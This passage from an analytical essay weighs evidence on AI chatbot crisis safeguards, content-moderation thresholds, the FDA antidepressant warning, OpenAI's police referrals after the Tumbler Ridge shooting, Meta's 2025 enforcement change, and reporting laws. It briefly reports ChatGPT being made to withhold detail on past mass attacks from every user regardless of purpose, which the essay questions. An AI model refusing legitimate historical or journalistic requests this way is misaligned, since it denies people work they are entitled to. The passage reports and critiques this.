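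The estimate depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If something else reduced suicides after mid-2022, such as the end of the pandemic's disruptions, the estimate of 988's effect includes that reduction too. Patel and colleagues therefore compared states. Suicides were 18.2% below the prediction in the states where answered calls increased most, by 146%, but they were still 10.6% below it in the states with the smallest increases.

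If 988 caused the whole fall, states where its use grew little should have had a much smaller one. Their 10.6% fall suggests that other causes contributed everywhere, and the remaining gap of about 8 percentage points is a more cautious estimate of what heavy use of the line added. That estimate could be too high, because states that invested in answering calls may also have invested in clinics. It could also be too low, because the line may have saved people in the states where its use grew little. The study is some of the best evidence that a national line saves lives, but its figure of 4,372 is not a reliable count of the lives saved.

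A chatbot safeguard that refers people to a crisis line depends on persuading them to use it. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported a trial of one way to do this on Koko, a mental health app. Users whose posts were flagged by a classifier as a sign of crisis all got referrals to crisis services, and a randomly chosen half also got a short automated exchange about what might keep them from using the referrals. Only about a fifth of users in crisis had said they were very likely to use them. A few hours later, users who received the extra exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service.

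A chatbot company could easily repeat this kind of trial. It randomized people the classifier had flagged, and everyone received a referral. Its main weakness is that only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and people who had called may have been more willing to answer. The finding also makes it more troubling that chatbots in the tests by Nepal and colleagues so rarely asked reluctant users what was stopping them.

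There is much less evidence about what chatbots' own crisis responses achieve. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and found that chatbots offer validation and support but assess risk poorly and are slow to refer users to crisis services. None suggested unprompted that the user put dangerous items out of reach. The reviewers called for research on how the responses affect people's health over the short and long term.

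The closest thing to a trial of a chatbot's crisis response is a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, which its developers published in 2025. Among the trial's 210 adults, symptoms of depression improved more in those who used Therabot than in those on a waiting list. Crisis Now reports that when a user seems to be in danger, Therabot continues the conversation, a flashing button connects the user to 988 or the emergency services, and a staff member calls or texts. The trial was much too small to measure an effect on suicide attempts. It also couldn't have shown which of these measures helped, because every Therabot user had all of them. The phone call from a person may matter most, and it would be the hardest measure to provide for 800 million users.

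### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

Content moderation has better causal evidence, partly because the harm it targets happens on the platform, where the company can record it. Randomized trials are still difficult because a company would have to leave threats online on purpose, and people who discovered this could exploit it.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) avoided the problem by using Facebook's own thresholds. One of the three researchers worked at Meta. They analyzed 412 million comments that American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. Facebook's classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold unless the reader changed a setting. It deleted those that scored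 above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it. Users can't see the scores, so they can't deliberately keep a comment just below the threshold. If users whose comments were just above it then behave better than those whose comments were just below, the deletion is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, because they look for a sudden jump in the outcome at the threshold.

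Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold, for example after a user complained, and left up some above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion. Suppose Facebook deletes 70% of comments just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. In the next week, users whose comments were just above it break the rules 0.20 times on average, and those just below 0.25 times. Raising the deletion rate by 50 percentage points therefore prevents 0.05 violations per user, so each extra deletion prevents 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, violations on average.

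The researchers included comments within 0.05 of a threshold and gave more weight to the closest ones. Including comments further away provides more data but makes the two groups less alike. They found large effects among authors with no recent violations and in threads with up to 20 earlier comments:

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Author's violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
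| Author's comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

Deleting a comment roughly halved its author's violations over the following week. After four weeks, authors were commenting at nearly their usual rate but still broke the rules less often. Other people in the same thread also broke the rules less, which suggests that a threat can encourage more threats. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no detectable effect in threads of any length.

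These are effects on behavior after the deletion. Hiding a comment may still prevent harm because fewer people read it, but the study didn't measure that. The figures for deletion may be too low because the study compared deleted comments with those just below the deletion threshold, most of which Facebook hid.

The estimates may also be too high. The researchers counted a violation when Facebook hid or deleted a later comment, so if some commenters responded to a deletion by wording their threats more carefully, the count would fall even though the threats continued. The study also can't show whether fewer violent comments led to less violence.

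The method measures the effect of deleting comments only at the threshold, so Facebook can't conclude from it that deleting the most extreme comments has the same effect. But a company considering a slightly higher or lower threshold needs to know the effect of deleting borderline comments.

A chatbot company could use regression discontinuity without withholding help from anyone who gets it today. It could compare users whose messages scored just high enough to trigger a helpline banner with users whose messages fell just short, and check how many in each group tapped the number or sent more alarming messages later. This would help the company decide whether to show the banner to more people, but it wouldn't reveal much about users with the highest scores, who need the safeguard most.

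### How quickly content has to come down

Deleting a harmful post also protects the people who would have seen it later. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu modeled how much harm a platform prevents by removing content after a given delay. They treated a harmful post as the start of a chain in which each repost can lead to more, and counted the reposts that removal would prevent.

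In a simple version of such a model, each post leads directly to *r* reposts on average, and half of those appear within *h* hours. If the platform removes the whole chain after *t* hours, the share of reposts it prevents is

2^(−(1 − *r*) × *t* / *h*)

Suppose *h* is two hours. An ordinary post has an *r* of 0.5 and would get one repost in total, on average. A viral post has an *r* of 0.95 and would get 19.

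| Removal after | Reposts prevented, ordinary post | Reposts prevented, viral post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 35% | 90% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 66% |

Removing one viral post after a day prevents about 12.5 reposts, as many as removing 15 ordinary posts within an hour. Using a more realistic model, Schneider and Rizoiu similarly found that removal within 24 hours can substantially reduce the harm from the most viral content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter. Moderators with a long queue should therefore start with the posts likely to spread furthest.

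Actual delays are often longer than a day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) studied how long platforms take to remove illegal content and concluded that they fail to reduce exposure to it. This is compatible with the earlier result, which is about what a deadline could achieve rather than what platforms do.

Both rely on a model to estimate how far a deleted post would have spread, since nobody can observe this. If users save the post and upload it again, or move to another platform, removal prevents less than the model predicts. A count of reposts, like prevalence, ignores how severe the content is.

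### The cost of a warning

A precaution can also cause harm, which may be as hard to see as the harm it prevents. American regulators' warning about antidepressants for young people is one of the best-studied examples. Researchers have argued for two decades over whether it reduced or increased deaths.

In October 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered manufacturers to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every antidepressant. The evidence, given in FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, came from 24 trials with over 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, and no patient died by suicide.

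Because the trials were randomized, the doubling is good evidence that the drugs caused some of these events. The absence of suicides is weak evidence that the drugs don't cause deaths. Even if all 4,400 patients had taken a drug, seeing no suicides would be consistent, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to 68 per 100,000 during the trials, which lasted at most four months. The worldwide rate for all ages is about 9 per 100,000 per year. Most trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal.

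The events ranged from passing thoughts of suicide to actual attempts. Pies objects to combining them, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning and reply that suicidal thoughts among adolescents do predict later attempts. They also point out that the increase remained after experts who didn't know which patients had taken a drug reclassified the events.

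The FDA asked doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch new patients closely. It didn't tell them to stop prescribing, but frightening headlines followed, and many doctors and parents avoided the drugs.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, estimated the consequences from the records of 11 American health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change into the period after it and treats the projection as the counterfactual. They fitted the earlier trend to 2000 through most of 2003, left out the months when the FDA issued its warnings, and compared the projection with what happened from 2005.

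By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below the projection. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above it. Among young adults, antidepressant use was 24% below the projection and poisonings were 34% above it. Together, the two groups had about 77 more poisonings than projected, but suicides did not change.

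Critics first attacked the measure that Lu and colleagues used as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues describe a response by Catherine Barber and two colleagues. Two of the three had worked on the study that Lu and colleagues cited to justify the measure. According to the response, the measure detects only about 40% of suicide attempts, and a third of the American poisonings in the earlier study were not attempts. Lu and colleagues had reported a better figure, from Canadian patients. Barber and colleagues also listed five other data sources that showed no rise in attempts or suicides.

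An imperfect measure can still show a trend if its errors stay constant. It would mislead if, for example, more young people began misusing psychiatric drugs for pleasure in the same years. A check by Lu and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. When they counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 14%, and they found no change among young adults. A real rise in suicide attempts should probably have appeared in both counts.

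Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions could lead to more poisonings with psychiatric drugs. This objection is weaker, because the measure covers many drugs besides antidepressants, and a teenager may take someone else's medication.

The comparison group was another problem. Lu and colleagues used five million older adults as a control because the warning wasn't about them, but antidepressant use fell by 14.5% in that group too. Either the warning had affected them as well, or something else was reducing prescriptions at every age.

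The finding that suicides did not change gives neither side much support. At the reported rates, the adolescents in the study would have had between three and nine suicides per quarter. An increase of a fifth would have added about one death per quarter, too few to distinguish from chance.

National death records contain many more suicides, but researchers still disagree about what they show. In 2020 Lu and another group of colleagues concluded that youth suicides had risen after the warnings. Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, applied several statistical methods to American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 without specifying the date of the warning. None of the methods found a change at that time. In their main analysis, suicides among adolescents began to rise around 2007, when prescriptions were rising again, and among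 young adults around 2001, before any warning. They concede that random variation could hide a small harmful effect.

The choice of years made an earlier claim look stronger than it was. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues noted that American youth suicides had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004, and predicted a further increase in 2005. According to Spielmans and colleagues, the 2005 rate was about the same as in 2004. The prediction therefore failed, and it was a better test of the claim than another look at the same years would have been.

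Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Several showed that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and that drug poisonings and suicides then increased. The reviewers firmly opposed the warning and called on the FDA to reconsider it. According to Patient Care Online (2024), Stephen Soumerai said the harms were too consistent to be a coincidence.

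The agreement among the 11 studies is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all examine the same warnings in the same country, and anything else that changed in those years could have biased all their results in the same way. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the 2014 study and the review, which makes the review a less independent judgment of that study. The fall in treatment is well established, and it is plausible but unproven that this fall caused more suicides.

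The warning was meant to make doctors monitor young patients more closely. The review's most useful finding may be that only one of the 11 studies measured whether they did. That study found no evidence that monitoring increased. If that study is right, the warning reduced treatment without leading to the closer monitoring that was supposed to make treatment safer.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Spielmans and colleagues mainly defend the label's statement that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in some young people, and the trials support it. Soumerai and colleagues judge what happened after the FDA published that statement, and a true warning can still do more harm than good.

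A rough calculation shows why it is hard to judge whether the warning did more good than harm. About 7,700 fewer adolescents in the study by Lu and colleagues were taking antidepressants than the earlier trend implied. If the drugs cause suicidal thoughts or behavior in an extra 2% of patients, as in the trials, the warning spared about 150 of them. Lu and colleagues also attribute about 22 additional poisonings among adolescents to the warning. Most of the 150 would have had suicidal thoughts rather than attempted suicide, and some of the 22 poisonings were not suicide attempts. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of treating depression. On these numbers, someone would reject the warning if they considered a poisoning more than about seven times as bad as a period of suicidal thoughts.

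Regulators have not settled the matter either. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator announced a new boxed warning in the leaflets for all patients on antidepressants, after patients and their families said the existing leaflets did not explain the risks well enough (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). Six days later, Pies and Dawson published their review of 13 studies that followed individual patients, concluding that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall and do not increase deaths by suicide among the young.

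The FDA could not have tested its warning by issuing it in some states before others, because the news reached every state on the same day. An AI company can usually stagger a new rule, such as one that makes its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. If it introduced the rule in randomly chosen regions first, it could check whether people there stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and, if they did, whether calls to helplines rose or fell.

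## What companies and governments did after public failures

Since the start of 2025, OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reviewers to report a user to the police, while Meta has raised its threshold for software to delete a post. Neither company published a trial supporting its decision. The argument over OpenAI has been about a failure to report a user before one of Canada's deadliest recent shootings, whereas Meta was reacting to complaints about false alarms.

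### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. After a human review, OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

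Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the ban public later that month, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting. Two days after they met, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the country's AI minister that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would report the same account if it discovered it today.

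O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had failed to detect. The company found the account only after the police released her name. A lower threshold for referrals would not have fixed this detection failure.

OpenAI probably began loosening its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after it, said the company had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". The letter doesn't mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old ones. By the company's own reasoning, such a review would have led it to refer this account to the police, perhaps in time. Reviewing old cases whenever the threshold is lowered would take fairly little effort, and the facts support doing that more than they support lowering the threshold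 again.

O'Leary knew what the user had gone on to do when she made her claim about the new criteria, and hindsight bias could make anyone confident that a new rule would have caught that user. Outsiders can't check the claim because OpenAI has not released the chats. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for details in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce them in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

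The province sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 21. Its most serious allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this. If it's true, the software and the reviewers both recognized the danger, and the failure was the leaders' decision. Better detection would then have made no difference, nor would looser criteria if executives could still overrule the people applying them.

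According to the province's filing, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That may be right, but a call eight months before the attack might instead have led to a short visit and a closed file. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but the effect of a call would have depended on how those institutions responded.

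Sam Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Hardly anyone now defends the decision not to call the police about this account, but OpenAI has not published how many other accounts looked like it in June 2025.

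### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's figure of over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 comes without a denominator or outcomes, so it can't show whether the looser criteria are working. The Brazilian case that OpenAI cited as support illustrates that a referral proves little by itself.

OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI. The FBI sent it to a cybercrime unit in Brazil's justice ministry, which forwarded it to the state police. Officers stopped him as he left work. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), he admitted talking to the AI but denied intending to kill his son, and the police seized his phone to compare its contents with the chats. Rijo reports that he left custody on August 13, after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

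His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked the replies that could have shown whether he was writing a story, answering leading questions or planning a murder. Brazil's courts may still decide that he was dangerous. Until they do, the referral could be either a rescue or a false alarm that took almost two months of an innocent man's life, and OpenAI's count of referrals includes it in both cases.

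Public databases can count a referral as a success too early. An AI-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) credits the alert with "prevention of potential harm". The summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), about the financial analyst who threatened his former girlfriend, makes the slightly weaker claim that harm was "plausibly prevented".

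The Florida referral has much stronger support, because there was evidence beyond the chats. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that the man repeatedly called and texted the woman and sent her photographs of guns. Police can find such evidence soon after a referral, long before a verdict, so the share of referrals in which they find it would be a practical measure of referral quality.

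OpenAI already publishes better figures on government requests for user data than on its own referrals. For the second half of 2025, it listed 10 emergency requests and said it had disclosed data in response to one. A similar table for referrals could give the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, without identifying anyone.

### Figures that would show whether the change was right

Even complete outcomes for all 200 referrals would not be enough to judge the new criteria, because some of those users would have met the old ones. The important cases are those the change added. Suppose that the old criteria would have produced 50 referrals in the quarter and the new ones produce 200:

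| | Old criteria | New criteria | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Users who were really dangerous | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Precision | 40% | 13% | 4% |

On these invented numbers, OpenAI could truthfully say that 13% of its referrals concerned a dangerous person, but only one in 25 of the referrals added by the change did. The 144 extra false alarms may be acceptable for six chances to prevent a killing if the police talk to each person and leave, but they're much harder to justify if the police jail people for 54 days.

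OpenAI could fill in a table like this fairly easily. According to OpenAI, its reviewers assess serious cases using structured criteria, so they could record whether the old criteria would have covered each referral. The police could then report what they found. Many police forces would not do so, but even incomplete figures for the added referrals would be more informative than an exact total.

OpenAI also needs to know what happened to the people it didn't report. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was one of an unknown number of users it had banned for violence without telling the police. If one in 100 of them became a killer, the old threshold was reckless, but if it was one in 100,000, even a perfect reader of chats might have struggled to pick her out. Independent researchers could take a random sample of these accounts and check after a year or two how many of their owners had been charged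 with violent crimes. This would require sharing very private data, which is a real objection, but studying a small sample under a court's supervision would be less intrusive than reporting everyone in it to the police.

Prevented attacks would still be almost impossible to count, but OpenAI could show that its added referrals often led police to weapons or earlier threats and harmed few people who posed no danger. Accepting the change on that evidence would be reasonable.

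The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026, is the obvious place for these figures. OpenAI has promised "anonymized examples" and "relevant data", as Rijo noted, but not a count of banned accounts or of referrals by country. Examples selected by the company would have the same weakness as cases selected by lawyers. The report could describe many foiled plots accurately without showing how many farmers had spent weeks in a cell for each one.

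### Meta moves the other way

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

Kaplan said Meta's software would keep searching for the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe ones, the company would usually wait for a user to report a post, and it would require a higher level of confidence before its software deleted anything. Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the United States and permitted some posts about immigration and gender that it used to ban. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the effect of the higher threshold more plainly than most companies have: "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

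Meta had other motives besides the false alarms. Zuckerberg also called the recent elections a cultural tipping point, and the announcement came two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, whose party had accused Meta of censorship for years. False alarms usually stay private, but politicians and their supporters had complained publicly about theirs. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, later criticized the company for acting hastily and publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights.

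A decision made for suspicious motives can still be right, and Meta has published more figures for judging its change than OpenAI has. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta said the prevalence of most other kinds of harmful content was largely unchanged.

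A company can halve its mistakes just by deleting fewer posts, without becoming more accurate. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025 put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore still a mistake, which is at the low end of the error rate Kaplan had estimated before the change.

The two results together give a rough estimate of how far correct removals fell. If 15 of every 100 removals used to be mistakes, and mistakes have halved to 7.5 and now make up 10% of removals, there are now 75 removals for every 100 before. Correct removals have then fallen from 85 to 67.5, or by about a fifth. The calculation mixes American and worldwide figures from different quarters, so the true fall could be quite different. But it suggests Meta reduced its mistakes mostly by removing less, and only partly by getting better at telling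 harmful posts from harmless ones.

Meta deleted far fewer harmful posts, but their prevalence rose less than that drop would suggest. Hardly anyone may have been seeing some of those posts, since deleted spam often has few readers. Meta may also have stopped counting some posts as harmful when it changed its rules. The rise of around 40% in graphic content is difficult to dismiss, though it may not last.

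Later figures are harder to interpret. In the third-quarter report, Meta recorded higher prevalence for several kinds of content and attributed this largely to changes in how it trains the reviewers who label the samples. If that's right, most of the increase isn't real, but readers also can't compare these numbers with those from before January 2025. Meta could have prevented this by having reviewers relabel some of the old samples under the new training.

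On this evidence, the change reduced mistakes, as Kaplan promised, but increased exposure to at least one kind of harmful content. It is not clear whether anyone was hurt as a result. Someone who values open debate highly could cite Meta's own figures to defend the change, and someone who worries about harassment could cite them to oppose it. That debate is better informed than the one over OpenAI's referrals, where neither side has any figures.

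### Why prevention earns so little credit

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation beforehand. This gave presidents an electoral incentive to favor relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

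The result is about money that people received, and a family may thank the government for a check without having thought about prevention. Voters may also have good reason to be wary of paying for precautions, because they can see that a levee was expensive but not whether a flood would have come or whether the contract was awarded as a favor. Politicians face the same incentive whichever explanation is right.

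The people who judge AI companies have the same limited view as voters. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced ministers from two levels of government, a provincial lawsuit and dozens of claims by victims. Probably no one would sue because a reviewer correctly judged a frightening chat to be fiction and closed the file. An executive who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to lower the threshold for referrals until false alarms become as embarrassing as missed threats. The public tends to have little sympathy for a man who discussed killing his son, even if he was referred by mistake, so for violence that threshold may be far below the best one.

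*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how concern about a danger can grow. People who hear about a danger recall it more easily, so they think it's more likely and mention it to others, who do the same. People with doubts stay quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists, politicians and companies that encourage this process for their own ends. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Fear about it in the late 1970s helped produce an expensive national law on toxic waste, although they thought the evidence that residents had become ill was weak.

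In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading chats linked to a man accused of killing two people at a university, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). They will make ChatGPT less useful to some historians and reporters, who are unlikely to object publicly. The benefit depends on whether a would-be attacker would learn anything from ChatGPT that a search engine would not have found, and OpenAI gave no estimate of that.

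A cascade is supposed to spread without much new evidence, but after Tumbler Ridge people learned that OpenAI had flagged the killer, that reviewers had considered a referral, and that she had a second account. News like that should raise concern. Until someone measures the actual danger, it's very hard to distinguish a cascade from a public that is learning quickly, so the theory is more useful for warning that a cascade could happen than for showing that one has. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real risk that officials have neglected.

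### Whether public failures force repairs

Defenders of public outrage can point to the protections for minors that chatbot companies added after families began suing. OpenAI launched parental controls in late September 2025, about a month after the Raine lawsuit. In December it added rules for how its models should treat users under 18 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had faced suits since 2024, barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

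The speed of the changes supports the argument. An alert to parents takes little technical work once a company has software that detects distress. OpenAI already offered such software to other developers but had not built the alert. On the day of the Raine lawsuit, the company said that parental controls were coming, so some version may have been on its way regardless. The lawsuit and the headlines probably brought it forward, which matters if even a few families needed it that autumn.

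The evidence on whether the repairs worked is mixed. The best evidence that they did is OpenAI's own estimate that bad answers in sensitive conversations fell by about two-thirds after its October 2025 update. But Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, described a report that found ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers failed to alert parents. Days earlier, the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

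Tests of this kind look for weaknesses, so they don't establish how often a real parent would miss a warning. But an alert is the easiest part of the system to test, because it either arrives or it doesn't. More than a year after Adam Raine's death made alerts a leading demand, outsiders could still find cases in which none arrived. Public pressure got the feature announced but apparently didn't make it reliable. A company gets most of the credit when it announces a feature, just as a president gets most of the credit when relief money arrives.

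Public attention also directs repairs toward the failures that made the news. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI sampled its own conversations and found a rise in answers encouraging emotional dependence, which no family or reporter pointed out. A repair may also be too broad. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers removed the danger for those who obeyed it, but also removed whatever comfort some of them had been getting. Nobody has published a good count of how many lost something useful, or how many moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

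The antidepressant warning shows that a response to real harm can go wrong. The defenders are right that public failures force companies to act, and probably right that some of these actions were overdue. But finding out whether the actions help means continuing to measure their effects after news coverage ends, and companies have little reason to pay for that unless a law requires it.

### What the law makes companies count

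California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first major American law to require chatbot companies to report a count regularly. It covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. A company must have and publish a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, it must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals it made in the previous calendar year.

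A count of referrals has most of the faults of the other raw counts. Suppose two companies each report a million referrals, but one had 1.1 million conversations in which a user was in danger and the other had 5 million. Their reports to the state would look the same, even though the first company missed at least 9% of these conversations and the second missed at least 80%.

Current chatbots almost always offer a crisis line number when a user clearly states a suicidal thought, so the law mostly measures something companies already do. It doesn't require companies to report how many users tapped the number, how many were put off by it, or how many received a harmful answer in the same conversation. It also lets injured users sue, which gives companies a reason to display the number constantly.

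An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required regular audits by an independent third party, but legislators removed the requirement. Audits would have cost companies more than counting referrals, and auditors would have needed access to very private conversations. But reviewing a few thousand random at-risk conversations would reveal far more about missed cases than a count of referrals would.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires similar crisis procedures but no public count. In Washington State, HB 2225, a bill from the 2026 session, would require companies to publish the number of crisis referrals on their websites. That would make the count easier to find but no more meaningful. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a more ambitious ballot measure in California, which included independent audits of risks to children, with the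 results going to the state's attorney general.

None of this covers threats against other people. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian officials warned OpenAI that they would regulate if it didn't change its practices, according to Turki. A Canadian reporting law modeled on SB 243 would require OpenAI to publish the number of referrals it makes to the police, the only figure it has already disclosed voluntarily.

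Canada's Bill C-63, an online harms bill that lapsed in January 2025, was a better model, although it applied to social media and not to chatbots. It would have required large platforms to publish safety plans that assessed how effective their safety measures were and named the indicators they used. Companies could have chosen flattering indicators, but a regulator would have had the power to object. Companies would also have had to commit to indicators before knowing the results, which would have made it harder to present whatever happened as a success.

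A useful law could be only slightly longer than SB 243. It could require companies to have independent reviewers read a random sample of conversations and estimate both misses and false alarms, using the same definition each year. It could also require companies that refer people to the police to report how many accounts were reviewed and the outcome of each referral. Small companies would struggle to pay for this, so legislators might reasonably apply these requirements only to companies with more than a certain number of users.

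### Judging the system and owing something to the person

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the fullest case for regulating platforms this way. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Harvard Law Review, 2022), she criticizes treating moderation as a series of small trials, in which a platform decides whether each post broke a rule and a user can appeal. Platforms make millions of these decisions a day, mostly with software. Even a generous appeal process corrects mistakes one at a time, after the damage is done, and only for users who know how to appeal.

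The mistakes depend mostly on what happens earlier, when engineers choose what a classifier looks for, managers set its threshold and executives decide how many reviewers to hire for each language. Douek wants regulators to examine these choices. Regulators could require companies to explain them in advance, separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who handle growth or political lobbying, and submit to outside checks on the process. She argued in an earlier article that since errors are inevitable at this scale, a platform has to decide which kind it would rather make.

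Her approach would improve the argument about Tumbler Ridge. A regulator who followed it would spend less time on whether reviewers misread one account and more on who could overrule them, whether anyone reopened old cases when the criteria changed, and how the company chose its threshold. The regulator could examine these things before the next attack. It would also treat the Brazilian farmer's case as evidence about the referral process. If his lawyer is right that the police were sent only his half of the conversation, that decision would be part of the evidence.

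The objection is that the farmer's case matters for his own sake as well as for what it shows about the safeguard. If he is innocent, he is entitled to have his name cleared and to be compensated, however good the average referral is. The father whom Google reported over a medical photograph of his son wanted his account back, and a low overall error rate would not have resolved his complaint. Civil liberties groups have long asked platforms to give users notice and a chance to appeal, because a person who mistakenly loses an account or gets a visit from the police is wronged just as much however many cases the platform handles. Appeals also reveal mistakes that auditors have not thought to look for. The European Union's Digital Services Act sensibly requires both individual appeals and platform-wide risk assessments.

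Douek's stronger point is that redress for one person is a poor way to improve a system, though she doesn't deny that individuals matter. Redress and improvement conflict mainly when people use a single case for both. They may then take a family's right to an answer as proof that the threshold was wrong, or decide that the family is owed nothing because the threshold was sensible.

For decades, American vaccine policy has separated compensation for injuries from decisions about whether a vaccine should stay on the market. Since 1988, people who suffer certain serious injuries after a routine vaccine have been able to claim compensation from a federal program without proving that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A small tax on each dose funds the program. A payment doesn't imply that the vaccine should be withdrawn. Officials decide that separately, using rates of injury and disease. Claimants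 complain that the program is slow and rejects too many of them.
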